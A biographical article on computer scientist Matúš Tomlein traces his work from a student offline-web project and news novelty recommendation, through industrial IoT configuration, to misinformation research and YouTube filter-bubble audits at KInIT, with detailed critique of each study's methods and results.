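# Matúš Tomlein: his career in research and software engineering

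## Studies and Internet of Things research, up to 2018

Matúš Tomlein is a Slovak computer scientist and software engineer. He studied at the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies of the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava (FIIT STU), where he wrote a bachelor's thesis in 2012. He then took a PhD at Aarhus University in Denmark and was also a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. From October 2020 to April 2022 he worked at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent AI research institute in Bratislava. In 2021 he was first author of his best-known work, an audit of misinformation in YouTube's recommendations. He now works on data-collection software at Snowplow, and the company's library for Apple devices is among the pinned projects on his GitHub profile, *matus-tomlein*.

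### Bratislava and OwNet

KInIT's staff page for Tomlein, *Matúš Tomlein* (2021), lists a 2009 prize from the Circuits and Systems Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and a 2012 Dean's award from FIIT STU. It does not name the work behind either award.

In 2012, Tomlein and three fellow students, Ľuboš Demovič, Martin Konôpka and Marek Láni, were building OwNet, a program for schools with a slow or unreliable internet connection. They entered it in the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's international technology competition for students. Láni, Tomlein and colleagues (2012) describe the design as an "internet without the internet" in their slides, *Ako technológie pomáhajú zlepšiť svet* ("How technologies help to improve the world").

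It starts with a proxy, a program on the user's own computer that sits between the browser and the network. The proxy stores the pages the user has visited, which gives that user a personal offline web. Computers on the same local network share their copies, so once one pupil has opened a page, the rest of the class can read it without downloading it again. The team planned to extend the sharing from one school to several. Stored pages go out of date, and a school with a weak connection has little capacity to refresh them, so the team added a server with central services. They also added prefetching, which means downloading a page before anyone asks for it.

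The four presented the work at the faculty's student research conference as "Enhancing Web Surfing Experience in Conditions of Slow And Intermittent Internet Connection" (FIIT STU, *IIT.SRC 2012*, 2012). In *Študenti učia Keňu surfovať, aj keď nie je v sieti*, a report for the Slovak daily Pravda, Barát (2013) wrote that the students were successfully introducing OwNet in Kenya and would soon do so in Guatemala. They also hoped to help schools in Slovakia, some of which had slow connections and old equipment.

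The competition entry was also a degree project. Tomlein's bachelor's thesis, *Inovatívna aplikácia v rámci medzinárodnej súťaže* (2012) ("An innovative application within an international competition"), had the same title as those of his three teammates. Michal Barla, who mentored the OwNet team, supervised all four theses. FIIT STU's schedule of bachelor's defences, *Obhajoba bakalárskych prác* (2012), lists Tomlein's for 19 June 2012. Mária Bieliková, later a co-author of his misinformation papers, reviewed his thesis and chaired the committee. KInIT mentions no master's degree, but he still gave FIIT STU as his affiliation in 2014, when he published his first research paper.

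### Recommending news that is new to the reader

That paper was about recommender systems, software that chooses which items to show a user, usually from that user's past behaviour. Some use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar readers liked. Content-based systems instead recommend items similar to those the user has read, so someone who has read three articles about a new phone gets a fourth with similar text.

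Many news portals cover a small number of events, so recommending the most similar article often gives the reader the same story in other words. Earlier methods for recommending something new had mostly looked for the article least like those already read. But the article least like a phone review may well be a football report, which is new to the reader but of no use. *Method for Novelty Recommendation Using Topic Modelling*, by Tomlein and his faculty colleague Jozef Tvarožek, presents a method meant to recommend articles that contain new information but stay within the reader's interests. The paper appeared at a 2014 workshop (Gulla, Ollikainen and colleagues, *Proceedings of 2nd International Workshop on News Recommendation and Analytics*, 2014).

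Their method therefore finds relevant articles first, then looks for novelty among them. It uses the title of the last article the user read as a search query and sorts the results into clusters of similar articles. It keeps only the cluster that contains the article just read, so every remaining candidate is on roughly the right subject.

The second stage orders the articles in that cluster by topic. An algorithm called Latent Dirichlet Allocation finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of articles. Each group is a topic, represented as a list of weighted terms. Each article gets a set of probabilities that express how much of it belongs to each topic. For each user, the system stores the articles read so far and their topics.

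Some topics that the algorithm finds are junk, with no common subject behind the words. Others are coherent but cover what the reader already knows. To push both down the list, Tomlein and Tvarožek gave each topic a rank. They took its 100 best terms and worked out the inverse document frequency (IDF) of each, a standard measure that is high for a word found in few documents and low for a word found in many. The documents here were the articles the user had already read, so a high IDF marks a word that is rare in that person's own reading. The rank of a topic is

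TR = 1 − (Σ idf(t) × w) / |T|

where t runs over the terms of the topic, w is the weight of each term and |T| is the number of terms. The rank of an article is the average rank of its topics, weighted by their probabilities p:

AR = Σ (TR × p) / Σ p

An article that is three quarters about a topic ranked 0.8 and one quarter about a topic ranked 0.4 would score 0.7.

The first formula gives a topic with many unfamiliar terms a low value, because it subtracts the topic's large sum from 1. Yet Tomlein and Tvarožek write that novel terms raise a topic's rank. They do not specify the sort order, but the formula matches their explanation if topics are listed from the smallest value to the largest.

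Tomlein and Tvarožek tested the method twice. In the first test, five university students compared 152 pairs of articles from 11 technology blogs. A student saw one article with four to ten related ones below it, rated each related article on a three-point scale for novelty, relevance and interest, and picked one to read next. The researchers then checked four methods against these answers. Whenever a student had rated article A above article B, a method scored a point if it also ranked A above B. For the "read next" question, it scored if the student's choice was among its first three recommendations.

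"Ranked topics" is their own method. "Inverse similarity" selects articles whose sentences least resemble those already read, and "Topics JS" selects articles whose mix of topics differs most from the reader's history. "IDF-based novelty" averages the IDF of an article's words without using topics.

| Method | Relevance | Novelty | Interest | Read next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse similarity | 27% | 69% | 70% | 48% |
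| IDF-based novelty | 27% | 83% | 71% | 52% |
| Topics JS | 28% | 66% | 67% | 48% |
| Ranked topics | 48% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

Tomlein and Tvarožek stress the relevance column, where their method is far ahead. Tossing a coin would agree with the student on about half of the pairs, so the method's 48% means that it was roughly neutral about relevance. The other three methods tended to rank relevant articles lower, as one would expect of methods that search for dissimilar text. The simpler IDF method did clearly better on novelty, and the new method tied for last on interest. Its better result in the last column is harder to judge, because three guesses would succeed by luck 75% of the time with four candidates but only 30% of the time with ten. The ratings were also noisy. The students used the scales differently, some hardly ever chose the option "A lot of new information", and some found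 the question about interest unclear.

The second test was closer to real use. At a workshop of PeWe, a research group at the faculty, 23 students and graduates used a small news site that showed one article with six recommendations below it in random order. Two came from the new method, two from IDF-based novelty and two from MoreLikeThis, an ordinary content-based method that searches for articles sharing the most distinctive words of the current one. Their task was to read the article and choose the recommendation that looked most interesting. They read 310 articles, an average of 13.5 each.

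Participants clicked on 30% of the recommendations from the new method, 25% of those from MoreLikeThis and 23% of those from IDF-based novelty. (One click per page would have averaged about 17%, so people probably often opened more than one.) Among articles that readers stayed on for more than 15 seconds, the figures were 29%, 22% and 22%. MoreLikeThis fell the most, and Tomlein and Tvarožek suggest that readers left its articles early because they found little new in them. The two researchers used a Bayesian estimate to put the probability that the new method was the best of the three at 93%. They do not describe the model, so it is unclear whether it treated every click as independent, which matters because the 23 participants each clicked many times.

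MoreLikeThis, however, did best at ordering its recommendations. Its R-score, which gives most credit for placing the right article near the top of a list, was 24%, against 18% for the new method and 15% for IDF-based novelty. When lower positions were penalised less steeply, the scores were closer, at 21%, 19% and 16%. Tomlein and Tvarožek concluded that a news site should let readers choose between recommendations of similar and novel articles. That conclusion is sensible for a workshop paper, since the click rates favour the new method but the participants were few and all came from one faculty.

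### Aarhus: software for sites that differ

In his doctoral work, Tomlein moved from news to the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of physical devices, such as sensors and machines, that exchange data over a network. UCI ISR's *End Users as Developers in the World of Smart Things*, from a software research institute at the University of California, Irvine, describes how this usually works. Sensors detect a condition such as motion or temperature and stream the data over the internet, and the data can then trigger devices elsewhere that control the lights, the heating or a door lock. The same idea applies to factories. According to DTU's *The Internet of Things—and Machines* (2017), from the Technical University of Denmark, linking industrial machinery, robots and systems has considerable potential but requires a high level of security to prevent breakdowns and break-ins.

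According to KInIT, Tomlein's PhD was on the industrial Internet of Things and Industry 4.0, a common label for manufacturing with networked machines. KInIT does not give a date, thesis title or supervisor. Kaj Grønbæk co-wrote four of Tomlein's papers from these years, but this does not establish that he was the supervisor.

The papers deal with the difficulty of running the same program at industrial sites with different equipment. A developer of phone apps can count on every phone having a screen and a network connection, but industrial installations are less uniform. For example, one pumping station might have two pumps and a pressure sensor, while another has a single pump and a flow meter. A program that holds the pressure steady can run at the first station once someone has told it which sensor belongs to which pump, but it cannot run at the second, which has no pressure sensor. Someone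 who knows both the plant and the software has to work out whether and how a program can run at each site.

Tomlein's first papers on the subject, from 2016, used semantic models, which describe things and their relations in a form that a computer can reason over. "Semantic Model of Variability and Capabilities of IoT Applications for Embedded Software Ecosystems", written with Grønbæk, modelled the software. Variability here means the points at which a program can differ from one installation to the next, and a software ecosystem is a shared platform for which many developers can write applications, as they do for a phone. A second paper with Grønbæk, "Building Models of Installations to Recommend Applications in IoT Software Ecosystems", modelled the sites. A computer with both descriptions can compare them, and in the example above it would offer the pressure program only to the first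 station. The method is similar to recommending news to readers, except that it recommends software for industrial sites.

dblp's *Matús Tomlein*, his entry in a bibliography of computer science, also has a two-page paper from 2016 that he wrote alone, "Context-Aware Software Ecosystem for Industrial Products". It appeared at the same software architecture conference as the paper on variability.

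A program matched to a site must still be configured, and the next two papers concern the people who do that. "A Visual Programming Approach Based on Domain Ontologies for Configuring Industrial IoT Installations" was published in 2017. Visual programming lets a person build a program by arranging graphical elements instead of writing code. A domain ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate, for instance that a sensor measures a quantity and a pump moves a liquid. Together, they let an engineer work in the plant's own terms and give the software a basis for rejecting connections that make no sense.

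"Augmented Reality Supported Modeling of Industrial Systems to Infer Software Configuration" (2018) shifted more of the work to the computer. The 2017 approach had the user configure the installation. Here the user describes it with the help of augmented reality, which lays digital information over a view of real objects, and the software infers its own configuration from the resulting model. Describing a plant takes less knowledge of software, but the configuration now depends on the description, so a missing sensor or a wrongly drawn pipe can lead the software to infer a wrong setting. The paper runs to 17 pages in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. It is the longest of the Aarhus papers that dblp lists, and his first journal article there.

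### Carnegie Mellon, CharIoT and the 2017 award

During a visit to Carnegie Mellon, according to KInIT, Tomlein worked on activity recognition using IoT sensors, which means inferring what people are doing from the measurements of nearby devices. Homeowners can act on the knowledge that someone is cooking more easily than on a reading of 40 decibels or a change in temperature. KInIT gives no dates for the visit.

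In 2017 he also published "CharIoT: An End-User Programming Environment for the IoT" with Sudershan Boovaraghavan, Yuvraj Agarwal and Anind K. Dey. CharIoT was a tool for people to program the connected devices they live or work with, without relying on a professional programmer. The visual programming tool from Aarhus had the same aim but was specifically for industrial installations.

Both papers appeared at the Seventh International Conference on the Internet of Things in Linz, Austria, in October 2017, CharIoT as a two-page contribution. KInIT lists a Best Student Paper Award from that conference without naming the paper, but Mayer and Schneegass (2017), in their conference report *IoT 2017*, write that it went to Tomlein and Grønbæk for the visual programming paper. The main programme had 21 papers from 15 countries, and a committee of 41 specialists gave two prizes. The prize for best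 paper overall went to Frank Alexander Kraemer and colleagues for a method of predicting how much solar energy small IoT devices will have available.

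## Misinformation research and colleagues at KInIT, 2019 to 2022

In September 2019, a year after his last Aarhus paper, Tomlein published his first paper on misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive). The last author listed was Mária Bieliková, who had reviewed his bachelor's thesis seven years earlier. According to KInIT's *Ivan Srba* (2021), a profile of another colleague, she also led PeWe, the group that held the workshop where Tomlein had tested his news recommendations. He was therefore probably returning to people he already knew.

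dblp lists eight misinformation papers by Tomlein from 2019 to 2023, all of them with Bieliková. He also worked "in industry as a data scientist", according to KInIT, which does not name an employer.

### Bieliková's group and its new institute

The 2019 paper predates KInIT, a non-profit institute that Bieliková and her colleagues founded in 2020 to connect academic research with business. Bieliková had helped to found FIIT STU and had been its dean, but came to believe that some problems of Slovak research could not be solved from inside the public universities. In an interview, KInIT's *Meet Mária Bieliková* (2025), she recalls that they had no chance of public money at first. ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics, Seesame and Softec paid for the start. The founders announced the institute in August, hired 24 people within three days and began work around the start of October.

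Tomlein became a researcher at KInIT that same month, so he was one of its first employees. He left in April 2022, according to the institute's page on *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), a prize-winning study by Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues.

Bieliková has led KInIT since it was founded, and KInIT now lists her as director general. Three other colleagues co-wrote most of Tomlein's papers from these years.

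Jakub Šimko (spelled Simko in the papers) co-wrote seven papers with Tomlein and was first author of both papers on the eye-tracking study described below. He worked on misinformation and social media audits, according to KInIT's *Jakub Šimko* (2021). He is now a lead researcher at the institute and sits on its board of trustees.

Ivan Srba co-wrote six papers with Tomlein, including one on a medical misinformation dataset that lists Srba as first author. Srba was a researcher at KInIT then and still is. He now also heads AI-Auditology, a large project on auditing social media algorithms.

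Branislav Pecher also co-wrote six papers with Tomlein. Pecher was then a doctoral student of Bieliková and Srba, according to an earlier version of his KInIT profile, *Branislav Pecher*. He has since finished his doctorate and now works at KInIT as a researcher on large language models and social media audits.

### How students and fact-checkers read fake news

Tomlein's first paper with the group was *Fake News Reading on Social Media*, by Simko, Hanakova and colleagues, on which he is fourth of six authors. He is third of six on the longer journal version, *A Study of Fake News Reading and Annotating in Social Media Context* (Simko, Racsko and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted to know how people behave when fake news appears in their feed. They also hoped to find cues that readers use when they correctly identify fake news and that detection software could learn.

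The researchers recruited 44 Slovak high-school students with an average age of 17.5, partly because young people in Slovakia are susceptible to misinformation and partly because students were easy to reach. Each student sat at a computer with an eye tracker, which recorded where on the screen they looked. The screen showed an imitation of Facebook with 50 posts. Each post had a headline, a picture and the first lines of an article, which the student could open and which ran to about 350 words.

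The articles covered 11 disputed topics, such as vaccination, migration and global warming, with at least one true and one fake article on each side of every dispute. Most came from Slovak news sites and known misinformation sites. When Simko and colleagues could not find an article they needed, such as fake news in favour of vaccination, they made one from an existing text, for example by multiplying the number of measles victims by ten. They removed the names of authors and outlets and gave all the articles the same layout, so that the students could judge only the content.

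The students went through the feed twice, for 12 minutes each time. Before the first pass, the researchers told them only that the study was about reading habits, and they browsed as they would at home. Before the second, the researchers told them that some of the articles were fake and asked them to rate articles from "certainly true" to "certainly false", at their own pace and without having to rate all 50. At the end, the students filled in a questionnaire about their interest in each topic and their opinions on it.

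Once the students knew about the fakes, they opened more articles on a topic that did not interest them. The average rose from 0.3 in the first pass to 0.7 in the second, while the average for a topic that interested them stayed at 0.8. Students used the button for reporting a post 12 times, and 10 of those posts were fake. This looked like a promising signal, but only half of the students pressed any button, and four of them accounted for most of the actions.

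The students rated an average of 29 articles each and were right 56% of the time. Simko and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Without those answers, the figure rises to about 64%, only somewhat better than guessing. Eight of the 50 articles were so deceptive that at most a quarter of the students' definite ratings were correct.

The researchers then compared the most accurate quarter of the students with the least accurate quarter. In the second pass, the most accurate students looked at each headline for an average of 2.0 seconds, compared with 2.9 for the least accurate, and spent about 7 minutes in full articles, compared with 5. Simko and colleagues conclude that the less successful students relied more on what they saw in the feed. Students who rated fewer articles were also more often right, and the researchers suggest that they took more time over each one. These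 students may instead have skipped the difficult articles. Each of the two groups compared had only 11 students, too few to show which explanation is right.

A follow-up study repeated the rating task with seven fact-checkers, who were journalists or activists experienced in debunking fake news. They had no time limit and took 27 minutes on average. Afterwards they watched a recording of their gaze and explained their decisions.

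| Correct ratings | True articles | Fake articles | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58% | 55% | 56% |
| Fact-checkers | 79% | 58% | 69% |

Almost all of the fact-checkers' advantage was on true articles, which surprised the researchers. They tentatively suggest that true articles contain more facts that an expert can recognise or verify. The comparison is rough, because five of the seven fact-checkers rated every article while the students could choose which ones to rate.

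In the interviews, six of the seven fact-checkers named the website's credibility and the anonymity of authors as cues, both of which the study had hidden. Several also missed being able to search the web. With only the text, professionals were wrong or undecided on about three articles in ten, which suggests that software may also struggle to detect fake news from its style.

### FireAnt: matching articles to checked claims

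The group's other approach was to compare articles with claims that experts had already checked. *FireAnt* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that does this for medical misinformation. Tomlein is fourth of its five authors, and Pecher presented it at a European machine learning conference. According to the paper, most detection tools judge a text by its characteristics without checking whether it is true. Such tools cannot explain their results well, and they make mistakes when the subject changes. A tool that finds a known false claim in an article can point to the claim and to the expert who refuted it.

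The difficulty is recognising a claim when an article puts it in other words. Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2022), in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, explain the method that FireAnt introduced, which divides the claim into single words, pairs of words and runs of three words. Fragments that are rare in the whole collection of articles get a higher weight. The program then looks for a sentence in the article that contains all the words of a fragment, accepting synonyms for medical terms.

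Shared words are not enough, so the program also compares meanings. It turns the claim and each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measures how similar the two lists are. For fragments of one length, the score is

S = Σ (w × sim) / Σ w

where w is the weight of a fragment and sim is the similarity between the claim and the sentence that contains the fragment. The upper sum covers only the fragments found in the article, and the lower sum covers all of them. The program averages the scores for the three lengths and decides that the claim is present if the result is above a threshold.

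The typical mistakes follow from this design. For the claim "Omega-3 fatty acids decrease triglycerides", the program also returned articles about other effects of omega-3. Those articles contain most of the claim's words and are close to it in meaning, but they never mention triglycerides.

Tomlein's KInIT page lists one project, *Misinformation Detection in Healthcare Domain*, which has the same subject as FireAnt. The Slovak-Israeli project ran from 2018 to 2020, with Bieliková as principal investigator and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University as partner. The page does not describe his part in it.

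### The Monant medical misinformation dataset

Researchers need articles in which someone has marked the claims to train or test such a system. Srba and colleagues found no large public collection of such articles for medical news, so they published one in April 2022, the month Tomlein left KInIT. He is the third of its seven authors.

Monant is the group's platform for collecting articles from the web. The dataset contains about 317,000 English-language articles and blog posts on medical topics from 207 sources, published between 1998 and February 2022. It also has about 3,500 medical claims, mostly from seven fact-checking sites. Fact-checkers had rated 983 of the claims false and 259 true, but 58% had no verdict, mostly because they came from a site that doesn't publish one until enough experts have voted.

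A mapping between an article and a claim has two parts, presence and stance. Presence is whether the article contains the claim, literally or in substance. Stance is whether the article supports the claim, contradicts it or stays neutral. Both are necessary because an article that debunks a false claim also contains it.

The group could not label every possible pair of article and claim by hand, and in most pairs the two would have been unrelated. They first used an ordinary search engine to pick likely pairs, but the article contained the claim in only about 10% of them. They then switched to their own matching method and built an annotation app that also worked on phones. The app showed the claim above the article and highlighted the sentences most similar to the claim.

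Tomlein is documented as one of the 28 people who did the labelling. The others included his co-authors and master's students. A label counted only if two people agreed on it. In fewer than 9% of cases, the first two disagreed and up to three more people looked at the pair. This produced 573 labelled pairs. The claim was present in 323 of them, and 309 of those also have a stance label: 203 articles supported the claim, 86 contradicted it and 20 were neutral.

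Srba and colleagues used these pairs to test three ways of detecting presence: matching words only, comparing meanings only, and the combined method from FireAnt. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real matches the method found. The researchers set the thresholds so that recall would be roughly equal.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
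|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 81% | 40% | 62% |
| Meanings only | 79% | 43% | 62% |
| Combined (FireAnt) | 91% | 45% | 67% |

The combined method was the best of the three. When it reported a match it was nearly always right, but it missed more than half of the real ones. The test was somewhat artificial because the group had chosen most of the pairs with its own matching method, and the claim was present in more than half of them. In the full collection nearly all pairs are unrelated, so there are many more chances for a false match and precision could be lower.

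The best method for detecting stance was a neural network that used only the three sentences most similar to the claim and the sentences next to them. The neighbouring sentences mattered because authors often put their arguments there rather than in the sentence containing the claim. The researchers trained the network first on about 20,000 examples from a 2017 competition, then on their own pairs from 2019 and early 2020. It reached 74% accuracy in repeated tests on those older pairs and 73% on newer ones from June 2021.

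The result on the older pairs is better than the one on the newer pairs, though the two look equally good. Among the older pairs, 61% of the articles supported the claim, so the network did clearly better than a program that always answers "supporting". Among the newer pairs, 75% did, and the same program would have beaten the network. Srba and colleagues say that their methods leave plenty of room for improvement and suggest trying newer language models next.

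The researchers nevertheless applied the two best methods to the whole collection, which produced about 51,000 automatic mappings. About 11% of the articles matched at least one claim. They then combined each claim's rating with the article's stance, so that an article contradicting a false claim counted as true on that point. Of the mappings from unreliable sources, 22% were classed as false and 17% as true, compared with 17% and 20% for reliable sources.

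The gap is surprisingly small, given how much the fact-checkers in the eye-tracking study relied on the source. Srba and colleagues conclude that a source's reputation is not enough and that articles need to be judged by their claims. That advice is reasonable, but these percentages support it only weakly, because most of the mappings had no verdict and errors in detecting presence or stance would tend to make a real difference between good and bad sources look smaller.

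The group continued this work after Tomlein left. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a 2023 paper on finding fact-checked claims in many languages. Srba, Šimko and Bieliková are among its authors, but Tomlein is not.

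## The YouTube audits and later evidence, 2021 onwards

In his best-known study, Tomlein and nine colleagues at KInIT examined whether watching misinformation on YouTube leads the site to recommend more of it, and whether users can reverse the effect. They call this effect a misinformation filter bubble, adapting an idea from Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, about personalised services that show people what fits their existing views.

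Tomlein and colleagues consider a user deeper in the bubble when a larger share of the recommendations is misinformation. Earlier researchers had shown how users get into such a bubble, but none had tested how users can get out of it, or "burst" it.

The study is a sockpuppet audit, which tests a platform from outside by having programmed accounts act as users and record what the platform shows them. Researchers can also recruit real people and collect the recommendations they get, which is more realistic. But people make their own choices, while bots follow the same script every time, so with people it is hard to separate the effect of those choices from the effect of the algorithm.

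### How the audit worked

The audit covered five conspiracy theories: that the US authorities knew about or organised the 9/11 attacks, that NASA staged the moon landing, that aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals ("chemtrails"), that the earth is flat, and that vaccines cause diseases such as autism. For each topic, the researchers collected 40 popular videos promoting the theory and 40 debunking it. Each video had at least 1,000 views because the team did not want its bots to boost obscure misinformation.

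The researchers ran ten bots per topic, 50 in all, between 2 and 31 March 2021. Each bot logged in to a YouTube account with an invented name and a birth date in 1990, and connected from northern Virginia. It then went through these steps:

1. It saved the videos on the YouTube home page and ran five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy".
2. It watched the 40 promoting videos in random order, each for up to 30 minutes. After every video it saved the 20 recommendations beside it and the home page.
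3. After every second video it repeated the five searches. It waited 20 minutes after each one, because earlier studies had found that a search can affect the next for about 11 minutes.
4. It did the same with the 40 debunking videos.
5. It cleared the account's history, so that another run could use the account.

The team chose the number of bots and videos based on trial runs. Identical bots shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so the team used ten per topic to reduce the effect of this variation. A bubble sometimes appeared after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more, so it settled on 40 videos.

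The bots recorded 17,405 different videos. Five of the researchers watched and labelled 2,914 of them, including every search result. Of the recommendations, they labelled only those beside the first two videos of a run and the last two of each phase. Usually one person labelled a video and a second checked the difficult cases. A video that promoted misinformation counted as 1, one that debunked it as −1 and a neutral one as 0. Videos that mocked a theory counted as debunking, and videos unrelated to misinformation counted as neutral. The team found 244 promoting and 628 debunking videos, and most of the rest were unrelated to misinformation.

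The misinformation score for recommendations is the average of the labels. Ten recommendations with three promoting videos, one debunking and six neutral would score (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. Search results need a different score, because people look mostly at the top of the list:

SERP-MS = Σ (x × (n − r + 1)) / (n × (n + 1) / 2)

where x is the label of the result at rank r and n is the number of results. With three results, the first counts three times as much as the last. If the first is promoting, the second neutral and the third debunking, the score is (3 + 0 − 1) / 6, or about 0.33. In the opposite order it is −0.33. On both scores, lower is better.

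### Into the bubble and out again

The results for the 9/11 topic came closest to what the researchers had expected. At the start, 14% of the top ten recommendations promoted misinformation and 83% were neutral, leaving about 3% that debunked it, for a score of 0.10. After 40 promoting videos, the promoting share had tripled to 43% and the score had risen to 0.42. After 40 debunking videos, the share had fallen to 13% and the score to 0.07, both close to their starting values.

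The other topics differed:

| Average score of recommendations | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching misinformation made the recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines. The moon landing recommendations improved, though this could be due to chance. Watching debunking videos then lowered the misinformation score for every topic, significantly so for all but the moon landing.

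A lower score can mean less misinformation or more debunking. For 9/11 it was mainly less misinformation. For the flat earth it was mainly more debunking, which rose from 16% to 48% of the recommendations. For vaccines it was both, as the share of recommendations promoting misinformation fell from 13% to zero and the share debunking it rose from 9% to 37%.

The evidence for getting into a bubble is also easier to interpret than the evidence for getting out. The first two columns of the table come from recommendations beside promoting videos, so the difference between them should be due to the bot's history. The last column comes from recommendations beside debunking videos, where YouTube might recommend more debunking to anyone, whatever they had watched.

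Tomlein and colleagues conclude that people with a history of watching conspiracy videos do not end up in a misinformation bubble when they search YouTube. The average score for search results went from −0.39 at the start to −0.42 after the bots watched promoting videos, a slight improvement, and then to −0.46 after they watched debunking videos. Results for the flat-earth searches improved significantly while the bots were watching flat-earth videos.

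### The comparison with 2019

The audit also partly repeated an earlier one, *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (2020) by Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra. They ran that audit in mid-2019 and, according to KInIT, did so at Virginia Tech. Tomlein and colleagues reused its five topics, its scores, some of its searches and every starting video that was still available.

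The researchers expected to find less misinformation. In 2019 YouTube had announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", such as flat-earth videos and false claims about 9/11, according to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022). In 2020 YouTube published further measures against conspiracy theories.

Instead, the overall scores had hardly changed. The average went from −0.46 to −0.42 for search and from −0.07 to −0.04 for recommendations, both slightly worse but within the range of chance. Recommendations on the moon landing had improved, with the share of debunking videos rising from 23% to 40%. Recommendations on vaccines had worsened, as debunking videos fell from 29% to 9% and videos promoting misinformation rose from 1% to 8%. The 9/11 recommendations also contained more misinformation, though not significantly, and led the bots to conspiracy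 theories about other subjects.

Tomlein and colleagues suspect that most of these changes came from new videos on YouTube rather than from its algorithm. The pandemic had produced many new videos about vaccines, and a Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title appeared in the chemtrails results. The methods also differed, as the 2019 bots watched 20 videos promoting misinformation and the 2021 bots watched 40. If a longer history deepens the bubble, similar scores could hide some improvement by YouTube. The comparison is good evidence that the problem had not gone away, but weaker evidence that YouTube's measures had no effect.

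### The award and the longer version

The study won the best paper award at RecSys 2021, the main conference on recommender systems, which accepted 18% of submissions that year. A doctoral student from KInIT, probably Pecher, presented it in Amsterdam and collected the prize, according to KInIT's *Insider's notes from an award-winning A-ranked conference RecSys*. The award also led to a short version at IJCAI 2022, a general AI conference with a track for prize-winning papers from elsewhere. Tomlein is also its first author.

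Tomlein seems to have given no interview or public statement on AI or platforms. His co-author Róbert Móro presented the study on Slovak television, according to KInIT, and Šimko discussed it with a Slovak news site, according to KInIT's *Jakub Šimko on disinformation algorithms and AI solutions for the future*.

A longer version, *Auditing YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022), came out in a journal in March 2023, with Srba as first author and Tomlein as third. The team used the same recordings from March 2021 but labelled far more of them. They had not labelled the home page by hand because it contained too many different videos. For the longer version, they adapted a neural network from another group's work and trained it on 2,622 videos that people had labelled. The network used each video's title, description, transcript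 and top comments to label another 13,801 videos.

The network was right 82% of the time in tests. It did worse on videos promoting misinformation, the most important category, finding only 65% of them and mistaking 17% for debunking videos. Of the recommendations it labelled, it classed 56% as debunking, compared with 19% in the sample labelled by hand. The two samples come from different points in the runs, which may partly explain the gap, but the network may also have classed too many videos as debunking. Its results are therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for estimating how much misinformation YouTube recommends.

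Home page recommendations do not appear beside any particular video, so they help show whether debunking videos burst a bubble. The home page's score improved significantly after the debunking videos in four of the five topics. The exception was 9/11, the clearest success in the earlier table. For that topic, videos promoting conspiracy theories rose from 3% of the home page to 19%, then fell only to 15%. A user could therefore see normal recommendations beside a 9/11 video and still find conspiracy theories on the home page.

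Srba and colleagues also found that the score mostly rose gradually while the bots watched misinformation, then dropped suddenly in most topics after the first debunking video. To measure how sudden the drop was, they drew a straight line between the scores at the start and end of the debunking phase and added up the differences between the actual scores and that line. For vaccine recommendations the total was −11.5 over 40 videos, so the score was on average almost 0.3 below the line. For 9/11 the total was −3.3, which means the decline was much steadier.

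They conclude that recommendations depend strongly on what the user watched last. This is encouraging for someone who wants to leave a bubble, since a single video already helps. But an effect that appears so quickly might also disappear quickly. The runs ended with the debunking videos, so the study did not test what would happen if the user went back to conspiracy theories.

In 2021 the researchers reported that search results were significantly better at the end of the experiment than at the start for four topics. The longer journal version reports this for only two, the flat earth and vaccines.

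### Bots and real people

The audit's bots watched 40 conspiracy videos in a row and then 40 rebuttals, which few people do. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that bot audits can show how YouTube's algorithm behaves by default but not what people encounter in daily life, because bots have no account history and do not really engage with videos.

In 2020 Brown and her colleagues had therefore studied about 530 real users recruited through Facebook advertisements. A browser extension collected the recommendations they saw during a task on YouTube. For about 3% of them, the recommendations became politically more extreme and narrower, which the researchers classed as falling into a "rabbit hole". Most people saw only slightly more content from their own political side. Brown points out that 3% of YouTube's users would still be a very large number of people.

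Her criticism applies only partly to the KInIT bots, which logged in and built up a history. But the researchers chose that history, and the bots never clicked on anything YouTube recommended. The results also do not contradict each other. Brown's team measured political leaning, not misinformation, in a group of volunteers who were younger and more left-leaning than the general population. The KInIT audit describes what YouTube recommended to an account that had watched a lot of misinformation, but it cannot show how many people have such an account.

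The KInIT researchers acknowledge much of this. Their bots only searched for and watched videos, whereas people also like them, subscribe, comment and follow recommendations. All the accounts had the same age and location, and all the topics were in English. The five topics left out newer theories such as QAnon, and covered COVID-19 only through vaccines. The team also could not tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the videos available.

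Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues published the conference version, *Black-box Audit of YouTube's Video Recommendation*, in 2022. In it they propose bots that behave more like people, with habits learned from a platform's typical users. They also want audits to cover several platforms and languages.

### Continuous audits and the evidence since

The group mainly calls for independent oversight of large platforms. Tomlein and colleagues write that platforms mostly evaluate their own efforts to counter misinformation, and that outsiders can hardly check the results because platforms are reluctant to share data. A single audit does not solve this, since both the videos and the algorithm keep changing. In the short 2021 paper *Towards Continuous Automatic Audits of Social Media Adaptive Behavior*, Šimko, Tomlein and colleagues therefore proposed audits that run continuously and automatically.

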